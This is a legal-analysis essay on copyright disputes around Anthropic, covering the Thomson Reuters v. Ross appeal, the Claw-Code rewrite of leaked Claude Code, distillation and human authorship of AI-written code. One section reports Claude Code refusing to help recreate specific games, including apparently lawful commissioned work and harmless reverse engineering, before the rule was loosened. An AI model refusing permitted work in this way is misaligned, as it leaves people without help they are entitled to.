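That probably leaves much of the case against the company intact. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that Amodei challenged the claim that he personally infringed by torrenting. Anthropic challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and about copyright management information, such as the names of a song's writers. It did not ask the judge to dismiss the claims about its own training and torrenting.

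### Training a direct competitor

Only one federal appeals court has ruled on fair use in AI training so far, and it ruled against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions.

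To train it, Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant." They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. It showed Ross's customers only the text of public court opinions, never the headnotes.

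Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, finding that Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute." He added that harm to a potential market for AI training data would be "enough." A law professor's commentary, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), faults him for treating market harm as the most important factor but concedes that his finding of harm may have been reasonable on these facts.

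The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements and charged similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

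Ross argued that training a program on headnotes differs from showing them to lawyers. The judge accepted that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The court therefore found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

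Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million court opinions that anyone may copy, but using Westlaw's headnotes was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The 2,243 headnotes at issue were about one in every 12,500 on Westlaw, but that didn't help Ross because the court treated each headnote as a complete work. The court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

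The Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross does not bind Judge Lee in California, and Ross's program only retrieved existing passages, so it was not generative AI. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) points to two further differences from the cases against Anthropic: legal summaries are less creative than most of the works in those cases, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. Lawyers still expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in the other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use.

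Both sides in the lyrics case could use it. Anthropic can say it built a general-purpose assistant, not a lyrics website. The publishers can answer that Anthropic trained Claude partly to answer requests for lyrics, just as Ross trained its program to answer the kind of question Westlaw answers. They can also quote the line about ease in response to Anthropic's claim that it picked up their songs as a byproduct.

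### The same test for the code and the lyrics

Even an exact mirror of Claude Code competes with Anthropic less directly than the company's defenders suggest. Anyone can download the runnable version of Claude Code for free, and Anthropic charges for the AI model behind it. A person who built and ran an unchanged copy from a mirror would still have to pay Anthropic for the model.

Anthropic could lose customers when a developer changes the code to connect the harness to another company's model, because those customers would no longer need Anthropic. Courts also ask what would happen to the market if many people did what the defendant did. If anyone could post the source code, modified versions would be easy to make. A person who posted a mirror would have to prove fair use, and would struggle to show that the copying was harmless. Anthropic would therefore probably win on market harm, though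 it does not appear to have shown that it lost any customers because of the leak.

A rival company that put Anthropic's code into its own coding assistant would do more damage than most mirrors, because it would sell to the same customers. OpenAGI, a modified assistant that GitHub removed in 2025 at Anthropic's request, came close to this.

If the rival instead used the code to train a system for building a competing assistant, its position would be much like Ross's. Its customers would never see Anthropic's code, just as Ross's never saw a headnote, but the copying would still help it win customers from the owner. The rival could point out that programs are more functional than headnotes, and that courts let companies copy code when they need to reach its unprotected parts. Ross made a similar argument and lost because it had free material to work from. The rival could likewise train on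 the many open-source programs whose owners allow training, so it would have to explain why it needed Claude Code.

Whether training Claude on lyrics competes with the originals depends on what Claude produces. When it prints the full words of a song, the user has no reason to visit a licensed lyrics site. That output is at least as direct a substitute as a mirror of Claude Code, and arguably more so, because the user doesn't need to buy anything else from the publisher. The defenders' comparison works for a novel that Claude never reproduces, but it fails for lyrics that Claude prints in full. Anthropic's best answers, that its guardrails make such outputs rare and that the publishers' agents caused many of them, address the amount of harm but not the kind.

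A new song by Claude is more like a new coding assistant that contains none of Anthropic's code. Either may take customers from an older product without copying it. Under Alsup's approach, neither loss counts against fair use. Under Chhabria's, the publishers could argue that the new songs exist only because Anthropic copied the old ones, and Anthropic could make the same argument about assistants produced by a model trained on its leaked code.

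Anthropic would have trouble making that argument, because it has told Judge Lee that training on lyrics is fair use despite the publishers' complaints about dilution. It would also have trouble demanding the license fee that a rival should have paid to train on Claude Code, because it denies that the publishers can claim a market for licensing their lyrics for training. A suit over subscribers lost to a direct competitor would not raise this problem.

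Anthropic's argument about who makes the copies could also be used against it. Suppose a rival trained a chatbot on the leaked code, and the chatbot printed long stretches of that code whenever a user asked. Anthropic would surely want to hold the rival responsible, but the rival could answer, as Anthropic does about lyrics, that the user made the copy.

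## Is learning from code, or rewriting it, copying?

No company is publicly known to have trained a chatbot on the leaked code. But within hours of the leak, a developer used an AI tool to turn Claude Code into a new program, Claw-Code. Anthropic compares Claude's training to a person's reading, and that comparison would also excuse a programmer who only read the leaked code. Claw-Code is a harder case because its developer published it.

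### An overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, was one of the heaviest users of Claude Code. Ten days before the leak, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had used 25 billion tokens on it in a year and had flown to San Francisco for the tool's first birthday party.

Jin told the story of the rewrite on the project's front page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026). He woke at 4 a.m. on March 31 to a phone full of messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his computer. He then "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and put the result online before sunrise.

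Jin did the rewrite with OpenAI's Codex, a competitor of Claude Code. He ran it through an add-on called oh-my-codex, which keeps Codex working in a loop and has several AI agents review the code at once. He says this setup handled the entire session, from reading the original's structure to producing a Python program with tests.

Jin's own description suggests that the early version was more modest than Freire or Jenkins made it sound. Several of its main files listed the original's commands and tools or printed summaries of the port's progress. He conceded that it was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement" for Claude Code.

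It still spread very quickly. Jin counted 50,000 stars on GitHub in two hours, and Gitpedia's *Claw code* later listed 192,918 stars and 109,979 forks. Stars indicate interest more than use, since anyone can give one without running the program.

The repository at first contained the leaked code itself. Jin wrote that he removed it after spending more time on "the legal and ethical questions." He added disclaimers that the project does not claim to own the original source and has no connection with Anthropic. These disclaimers would not help him in court, just as someone who copies a novel infringes even if they name the real author. The project later claimed that independent audits had found no Anthropic code in it. Jenkins points out that this claim remains legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code.

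Claw-Code has since moved to another programming language, Rust, and to a group called UltraWorkers. Elon Musk's company xAI gave the project free use of its Grok models, which Jin said "greatly helped with the rewrite." The program can run on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. But UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* calls the repository "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and recommends two other harnesses for real work. AI agents now maintain it, supposedly without human help.

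Anthropic does not appear to have acted against Claw-Code, and UltraWorkers was still offering the code in August.

### Was it a clean-room rewrite?

Jin called Claw-Code a "clean-room Python rewrite." In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the software that starts the computer.

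The separation is meant to create evidence that the second team didn't copy. A copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. If the second team never saw the original, any resemblance is probably there because both programs do the same job.

Jin's process had no such separation. The lawyers Gregg and Koustenis (2026) write in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that the leaked code went directly into the AI system that produced the rewrite, so it hardly matters whether Jin read every line himself. He read at least some of it, since instructkr says on the project page that he "originally studied the exposed codebase" to understand how the harness worked.

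The project also included a "parity audit," a command that compared the new program with a saved copy of the leaked one. A clean-room team would not have had the original to check against. Jin reported that the port mirrored the original's top-level files, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools "much more closely than before."

Jenkins quotes a commentator who thinks that in this case "the separation is architectural, not cognitive." That seems to mean that the new program's design separates it from the old one, even though its maker had seen the old one. This could be a good defense, but it is not a clean-room defense.

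AI tools might still manage a real clean-room rewrite if one model described the original and another wrote the new program from that description alone. The second model must not have been trained on the original, which would be hard to show for code that so many people have posted. No court has ruled on such an arrangement.

By Jin's own account, the "clean room" label is wrong. That doesn't make Claw-Code an infringement, because the law does not require a clean room. A programmer who has read someone else's code can still lawfully write their own program. To decide whether Claw-Code infringes, a judge would have to compare it with Claude Code.

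### How courts compare programs

The usual method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a job scheduler for IBM mainframes, with a component that let it run on different operating systems. Altai hired a Computer Associates programmer, who brought that component's source code with him and used it in Altai's competing product. About 30 percent of Altai's version of the component came from the stolen code.

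When Computer Associates sued, Altai's managers learned what he had done. They locked the code away, kept him off the project and had other programmers write a new version from a description of what it needed to do. The rewrite took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court found that the second did not infringe.

To reach that result, the judges compared the programs in three steps:

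1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the original at several levels, from individual lines of code, through the way its parts fit together, up to its general purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, it removes whatever copyright does not protect. That includes ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or by the need to work with other systems, and anything already in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It looks for what remains in the other program and asks how important the copied parts are.

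The court accepted that copyright can cover a program's structure as well as its lines of code, much as it can cover the detailed plot of a novel. Filtration removed almost all the similarities in Altai's second version. The Ninth Circuit endorsed this approach later the same year.

Under this test, copyright can still apply to a program after someone changes the order of its operations, contrary to Ball's claim. Moving lines around leaves most of them intact, and a court can still find that someone copied them. Even if every line is new, the program may keep the protected structure of the old one, as a reworded novel may keep the original's characters and scenes.

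If Ball were right, Claw-Code would almost certainly be lawful. Under *Altai*, it depends on what the two programs share after filtration.

A judge would probably filter out most of the similarities Jin listed. Copyright does not protect names and short phrases, and any coding assistant needs commands for reading files, editing them and running programs. The arrangement of nearly 2,000 files is more debatable, because many other arrangements would have worked. Copying it in detail could infringe, even in another programming language.

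Anthropic's best claim might concern the English instructions that a harness sends the AI model about how to behave, because they can be phrased in many ways. If Claw-Code repeated long passages of these instructions, those passages would be much harder to filter out than a list of commands.

### Copying a program in order to study it

Even if Claw-Code is lawful, Jin had a copy of the leaked program on his computer and put it through an AI tool. He needs a separate justification for those copies. The best precedents are *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, two Ninth Circuit decisions that Anthropic also uses to defend its training.

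Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. It bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, converted the machine code on the cartridges into readable form, and wrote a manual on what a game needed to run. Its programmers then used the manual to write their own games. The court held in 1992 that the conversion involved copying that would normally infringe, but that it was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to access the unprotected, functional parts of Sega's programs and no other way to do so.

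To build its PlayStation emulator, Connectix copied Sony's BIOS repeatedly over months of testing, though the finished program contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that Connectix could have made fewer copies. In 2000, the judges answered that engineers do not have to choose the most laborious method just to keep the number of copies down.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the copied code stayed in the finished product. Google copied about 11,500 lines into Android from Java, a programming language and platform that Oracle had acquired. The lines named and organized Java's ready-made functions, and Google wrote its own code to carry those functions out. The Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use, without deciding whether copyright protected the lines. Programmers had spent years learning the names, and the copying let them "put their accrued talents to work in a new and transformative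 program."

UltraWorkers could make a similar argument about any command names that Claw-Code shares with Claude Code, since shared names help people who know one tool use the other. But Google took 0.4 percent of the Java code at issue and used it for a new kind of device. Claw-Code does the same job as Claude Code on the same computers, and Jenkins doubts whether it is transformative enough after *Warhol*.

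#### What Anthropic made of these cases

In its March 2025 motion in the authors' case, Anthropic cited all three decisions. It called making intermediate copies to study relationships among words "a quintessential fair use." It argued that copyright gave the authors no right to stop it from "making copies in order to study Plaintiffs' writing," extracting the information that copyright does not protect, and using that information to build something new. It summarized *Google v. Oracle* as a case about "a new tool for developers on a potentially competing platform," a description Jin could also use to defend Claw-Code.

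The company then cited *Sega* to defend its pirated library. In its reply brief, it argued that the Ninth Circuit had looked only at Accolade's "ultimate use," not at each copy along the way. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He pointed out that Accolade had bought its cartridges and copied them "solely in order to discover the functional requirements for compatibility." Accolade's copying therefore had a single purpose, unlike Anthropic's library.

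Alsup added that the Ninth Circuit had expressly said intermediate copying can infringe even if the end product does not. In his view, *Sega* and *Connectix* spared engineers an "artificial hurdle," but did not give them an "artificial head start" by treating even the first copy as an intermediate one. He applied this reasoning only to the library. He cited *Sega* in Anthropic's favor on training, when he rejected the authors' complaint about competing books.

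Suppose a programmer reads the leaked code to learn how Claude Code decides what information to send to the model, takes notes, and writes a different harness. The copies made to study the code should be fair use under the argument in Anthropic's motion, and the company would have great difficulty claiming otherwise.

The programmer's case is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Alsup wrote that a fair-use claim is strongest when a productive use is "made possible only by borrowing from a specific work." Anthropic could have trained Claude on other books, but nobody can learn how Claude Code works by reading a different program. Anthropic could argue, however, that the leaked source was not the only way to learn this, because others had already partly reverse-engineered the tool, as Jenkins notes. It could also argue that Accolade and Connectix needed to make their products compatible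 with someone else's system, while a rival harness doesn't need to work with Claude Code.

Anthropic's argument would help someone who rewrites the whole program less, because its motion relied on the fact that Claude was not accused of giving users copies of the authors' books. If Claw-Code contains protected parts of Claude Code, Anthropic could object to it without contradicting its own argument.

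The comparison to reading doesn't extend to Jin's port either. Alsup wrote that someone who read all the modern classics, memorized them and emulated "a blend of their best writing" would not infringe. Jin's tools worked from one program and checked the result against it, which is closer to retelling a single novel. The Slashdot reader's argument about AI rewrites therefore fails, because training a model on millions of works is a different act from porting one program.

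### What Anthropic's terms forbid

A company can use contracts as well as copyright to stop people from learning from its product. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing AI models, and they restrict reverse engineering. A customer can break these terms by doing something that copyright law allows. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a software license that banned reverse engineering, even though the reverse engineering might have been fair use without the license.

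But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so Anthropic's terms don't bind someone who has never used Claude and downloads the leaked code from a mirror. Jin was a customer, so he had presumably accepted the terms. Anthropic could argue that he broke them by building a competing harness. He could answer that he built it with OpenAI's tool, working from code that Anthropic itself had made public.

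Gregg and Koustenis warn that a developer may breach a license or a duty of confidentiality just by feeding code into an AI tool, even if the output resembles nothing in the original.

#### Distillation

Anthropic's main complaint in 2026 about rivals learning from Claude concerned distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger AI model a great many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

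In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Jenkins, writing about the episode, put the phrase "IP theft" in quotation marks.

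A copyright claim would have been weak. Under its terms, Anthropic gives customers whatever rights it has in Claude's answers, and it is doubtful whether text written by an AI has a copyright owner. Anthropic would also have to explain why training on Claude's answers is infringement when training on novels is fair use. It could argue that the three companies, like Ross, were building direct competitors, but that would not show that Anthropic owns a copyright in the answers.

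Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek and other competitors relies on its terms of service, so it does not legally contradict the company's fair-use defense, which applies to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract. The two positions are harder to reconcile morally. Anthropic complained that competitors had taken the most valuable part of its work, cheaply and without asking, to train their own models, and authors say much the same about Anthropic. The company can point out that its competitors allegedly lied to get access, but it downloaded books from a site it knew to be illegal, which was not obviously more honest.

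Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had breached the site's user agreement by collecting users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic disputes the claims. If it argues that a website's terms cannot restrict training on public posts, rivals will cite that argument against it when it enforces its own terms.

Anthropic could reply that anyone can read Reddit without an account, whereas Claude's customers have to sign up. That difference is real but may not be enough. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed contract claims that the social network X had brought against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. He reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users, and that federal copyright law did not let it do so by contract. A company accused of distillation could make the same argument about Claude's answers, which Anthropic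 doesn't own either. Courts disagree about how broadly this principle applies, and it would not excuse fake accounts.

### Claude Code and copies of games

In late October 2026, Anthropic apparently began to restrict what customers could rewrite with Claude Code. A user on X published what he said was a new instruction that Anthropic's servers sent to the program, with no setting to turn it off. As quoted in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), the instruction allowed original games and games in an existing genre, but prohibited "a recreation of a specific existing game," even under a new name.

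*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not announced a change by November 1. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* says the purpose is to "prevent IP infringement." Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* describes the problem as a flood of cloned games, along with scammers who threatened to turn developers' demos into finished games before the developers could release theirs.

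The rule also affected people who said they had done nothing wrong. The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, wrote on GitHub that a blanket rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work." Anthropic's support bot reportedly replied that there were no exceptions.

That developer's evidence is not entirely clear. Constantin reports that Claude Code kept doing the work after the rule supposedly arrived, and refused only after the developer asked whether the rule applied. Another user on the thread objected that the work was no different from any other unauthorized port unless the rights holders had ordered it. Owning a copy of a board game does not give a client the right to have its artwork and rulebook reproduced.

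The instruction, as published, goes further than copyright law. It apparently told Claude Code to refuse to recreate how a specific game plays, even with new artwork and new code. Copyright doesn't protect a game's rules, so a developer may recreate gameplay this way. In a 2012 case about a *Tetris* clone, a federal court in New Jersey held that a competitor could use the same rules but had to stop copying the way the game looked.

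A company is free to refuse to help with lawful projects, and Anthropic's caution about other people's games counts against the charge that it cares only about its own copyright. Still, the policy is awkward for a company that relies on *Sega*, because a small studio that wanted to do what Accolade did might have found Claude Code unwilling to help. Tom's Hardware also reports that users had trouble getting Claude to help with harmless reverse engineering, though Constantin notes that separate security safeguards may have been the cause.

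Anthropic seems to have softened the rule within days. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* that Claude now offers to build an original game in the genre the user asked for.

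## Does Anthropic own code that Claude wrote?

Anthropic can object to copies of Claude Code only if it owns a copyright in the program, and US law grants copyright only for what humans create. But the company advertises that Claude writes most of its software. Critics say Anthropic therefore contradicts itself a second time, by telling customers that an AI wrote the program while telling GitHub that the program is its copyrighted work. Ball calls this an "additional wrinkle" in his argument. It could weaken the takedowns more than the rest of his argument does, though, because a takedown notice has no legal basis without a copyright.

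### What Anthropic said about its code

People who make the charge usually cite one of two figures, 100 percent or 90 percent. Nolan (2026) reported both in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, two months before the leak. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made a broader claim at a conference in June. Anthropic published its own measurement in *When AI builds itself*.

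| Date (2026) | Source of the figure | Claude's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Cherny | 100% | His own code over the previous two months or more |
| January | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | The whole company |
| January | Company spokesperson | 70% to 90% | The whole company |
| January | Nolan's article, apparently from the spokesperson | About 90% | Claude Code |
| May | Anthropic | More than 80% | Code merged into the company's codebase |
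| June | Cherny | 100% | Claude Code |

Cherny's 100 percent figure describes his own work since about November 2025. "I don't even make small edits by hand," he wrote. The figure doesn't cover code that he or his colleagues wrote earlier. His June claim covers the whole product, but he made it more than two months after the leak, so it is weak evidence about the version that leaked.

The 90 percent figure is the most relevant because it concerns Claude Code itself, at roughly the time of the leak. Heise and others cited it after the leak as a threat to Anthropic's copyright. But Nolan's article doesn't explain whether Claude wrote 90 percent of the whole program or 90 percent of recent additions, which could be very different amounts of code in a program more than a year old.

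Anthropic's May figure is easier to interpret. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, which the company's leaders include when they estimate 90 percent or more. Anthropic also admits that its method of attributing lines has gaps, and that some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools, not from people.

All of these figures count lines of code. An engineer who tells Claude exactly how to write a function and one who types "fix the login bug" both add to Claude's share, although the first may have contributed far more of the human authorship a court would look for.

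### Who counts as an author

The oldest relevant case is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), which concerned a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A printing company had sold thousands of copies without paying the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, and argued that a machine had made the picture. The Supreme Court sided with Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. It defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin."

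Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had generated, and named the machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that a human must author a work "in the first instance" for it to be copyrighted. The judges pointed to parts of the statute that make little sense for a machine, such as a copyright term that runs for 70 years after the author's death and rights that pass to the author's widow or children.

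Thaler also argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer, and lost on that too. As Ball explains, Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had directed the machine. The courts did not decide this because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office in time.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* reports that Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, had warned that the appeals court's reasoning would deprive photographs of copyright, while the government relied on the same 1884 case to defend the Copyright Office's refusal to register Thaler's work. The government's reading is more natural, because Sarony, the photographer in that case, made the choices that appeared in his picture, and Thaler had told the Office that he made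 none.

By declining the case, the justices neither endorsed the ruling nor extended it nationwide. Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on law and AI products, notes that no court has yet ruled the other way, and that none has applied the rule to code from an AI coding tool. The law firm Faegre Drinker considers it settled that an AI cannot be an author, but its *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats how far a person can own what they generate with AI as an open question. Anthropic's claim to Claude Code depends on that question, because nobody suggests that the program was made without people.

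#### Prompts, edits and arrangement

The fullest official answer is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). The Office concluded that a person who uses AI as an aid keeps the copyright in their own expression, even when the work also includes AI-generated material. It also concluded that copyright does not cover material if people had too little control over its expression, and that prompts alone do not give enough control with current technology.

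Revising a prompt many times does not change this. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI-generated materials and US copyright law* quotes the Office as saying that copyright rewards original authorship, not hard work. But a person can own any part of the output in which their own writing or drawing is still perceptible.

People can also gain copyright by creatively modifying, selecting or arranging AI output, according to the Copyright Office's position as described in Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025). The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes the Office's example of a film with AI-generated special effects. Copyright covers the film as a whole, but not the effects on their own.

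The report does not bind judges. The Office also published it a month before Anthropic released Claude Code, and based its conclusion about prompts on the technology available at the time.

#### The Allen case

*Allen v. Perlmutter* may be the first case in which a court decides whether prompting can make someone an author. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to create *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered prompts at least 624 times, picked an image, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

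The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated. He refused, so it registered nothing. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and chose among the results, but did not control how the picture looked.

Both sides have asked a federal judge in Colorado to rule without a trial. Allen filed his motion in August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office filed its own in January 2026. The judge does not appear to have ruled as of early December. Even a win for Allen would not bind a court in California, where Anthropic is based.

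#### From pictures to programs

The Office's *Allen* brief cites a case about software, *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989). A woman had described her company's needs to programmers but took no part in the coding, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author of the program. An engineer who tells Claude what a feature should do is in much the same position, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts in California.

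Someone can be an author without doing the typing. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, another case in the brief, a man assembled several maps and gave a printing firm detailed directions for combining them. An appeals court held that he could be the author, because the printer had only carried out his expression. An engineer who dictated a function almost line by line could make the same argument. Few people use Claude Code that way, since it is designed to spare them from specifying code in such detail.

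Anthropic could argue that Claude follows instructions more faithfully than Midjourney does. The Copyright Office relied partly on evidence that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions and starts each picture from random noise. A programmer can tell Claude what a function must do and test whether it does. But that is control over what the code does, which copyright does not protect. To claim copyright in the code, the programmer would have to show control over how Claude wrote it.

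Cherny said in June that in most Claude Code sessions, another copy of Claude writes the prompts. If Anthropic's engineers were already working that way before the leak, they had even less control over the wording of the code.

### Three parts of one program

The leaked program probably contains a mixture of protected and unprotected material. Three examples show how a court might sort it.

Suppose first that an engineer asks Claude in one sentence for a rate limiter, a component that stops users from sending too many requests. In the session Evren imagines, Claude plans the work, writes five files and goes through three versions, then the engineer reviews, tests and accepts the result. Probably nobody owns a copyright in those files. The engineer is like the builder in another case the Office cites, who sketched a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The court held that he was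 not their author. But if the engineer had written a page of English instructions for the model and Claude had copied them into a file, those instructions would still be protected.

Suppose Claude writes a 400-line file, and an engineer reorganizes it and replaces 150 of the lines by hand. Copyright can cover the engineer's new lines, and perhaps the new organization, but not the 250 lines that remain from Claude. A court using the *Altai* test would filter out those 250 lines, along with any purely functional lines the engineer wrote.

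The third example is the arrangement of the program's roughly 1,900 files. People may have made creative choices about what to include, how to divide it up and how the parts fit together, even where Claude wrote every line of a file. The Copyright Office accepted a similar claim in 2023 for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney images. It protected the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images.

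Copyright in an arrangement is usually thin. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court explained that someone who compiles facts can own an original arrangement of them, but others may take the facts and arrange them differently. Programmers tend to organize files by function, which leaves less room for creative choice than arranging a comic book does. If Claude proposed the folders and the engineers only agreed, there may be no human arrangement to protect.

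#### Why a complete copy still infringes

Someone who posts the whole program copies all of this. To win, Anthropic would have to show that the person copied more than a trivial amount of protected expression, but not that every file was protected. Similarly, a publisher can sue over a pirated anthology even if the copyright on some of its poems has expired.

If Claude wrote 90 percent of the 512,000 leaked lines and people wrote the rest, the human share would be about 51,000 lines, more than four times what Google copied from Java. Much of that share would be too functional to protect, and some may have come from automatic tools. But someone hosting a mirror would escape liability on the ground that Claude wrote the code only if a judge found that people contributed almost nothing original to the entire program, including its arrangement.

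A developer who copied only files that Claude wrote from short prompts would have a much better defense, though outsiders usually can't tell which files those are. A developer who completely rewrote the program would also benefit, because Anthropic would find few of its original lines in the rewrite. It would have to rely mainly on the program's structure and English instructions, and prove that people created them. Claude's share of the writing therefore weakens Anthropic's claim against rewrites much more than its claim against mirrors.

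### Replies to the charge

wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* makes the charge in its starkest form. The author, who is not a lawyer, argues that Anthropic's engineers supplied the design, which copyright does not protect, and that Claude supplied the code, which copyright would have protected if a person had written it. On this view, Anthropic owns nothing worth enforcing, and its executives' boasts have destroyed whatever claim it had.

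This is a good objection to the view that designing a system is enough to own the code. But it treats all design as unprotected, when under *Altai* copyright can cover some of a program's structure. It also assumes that Claude wrote everything.

Freire replies that "the 90% AI-generated figure does not mean 0% copyright." He thinks Anthropic's takedowns probably rest on what its engineers contributed by selecting, arranging and revising Claude's output, which are the contributions the Copyright Office recognizes. He also includes testing and integration. But testing code without changing it adds no expression, and integration counts only if the engineer makes creative choices about how the parts fit together.

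Evren's estimate is also rather generous. She thinks a programmer probably owns modules that they "substantially redirected," and she counts deciding what to reject as evidence of authorship. Allen rejected hundreds of images, and the Office still said he had not authored the one he kept. For the same reason, redirecting Claude by prompt probably wouldn't make a programmer the author of its code, though restructuring the code by hand would.

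Anthropic could also reply that people wrote the older code. The company says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before Claude Code launched in February 2025. That figure covers the whole company, and the team that built Claude Code may have relied on it sooner than others did. Still, people probably wrote much of the first version. Under the usual rule for employees' work, Anthropic owns what they wrote on the job.

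This makes the March 2025 takedown notices easier to defend than the 2026 one, because they concerned code from the tool's first weeks. By the second leak, Claude had had a year to replace that code, and Anthropic has not published how much of it remained.

Where Claude rewrote an engineer's file, Anthropic would own any human expression a reader could still recognize. A pending case in California may clarify how courts will apply this. Ankit Sahni had an AI tool repaint his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused registration because it could not separate his contribution from the tool's, and he sued in May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). If the Office's approach prevails, Anthropic might have no copyright in a file that Claude rewrote thoroughly enough, even if an engineer wrote the original.

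A defendant could use the boasts as evidence, but boasting doesn't forfeit a copyright. Cherny could explain that by "written by Claude" he meant that Claude did the typing, but that might not help much. He told Nolan in January that with Claude doing the tedious work, "I get to think about what I want to build next." That describes having ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

Anthropic's advertising and its takedown notices can therefore both be accurate if people wrote or creatively arranged a meaningful part of Claude Code, which they probably did. But the company's claim to the program is weaker than novelists' claims to their books, because nobody doubts that the novelists wrote them.

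### What Anthropic would have to register

Anthropic could send a takedown notice without registering Claude Code or explaining who wrote it, but it would have to do both to sue. Section 411(a) of the copyright statute bars the owner of an American work from suing for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that filing an application is not enough.

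The delay could matter if someone answered a takedown with a counter-notice, because Anthropic would then have to sue promptly to keep the code offline. Ordinary applications can take months, so if Anthropic had not already registered the program, it would have to pay the Copyright Office extra for faster processing.

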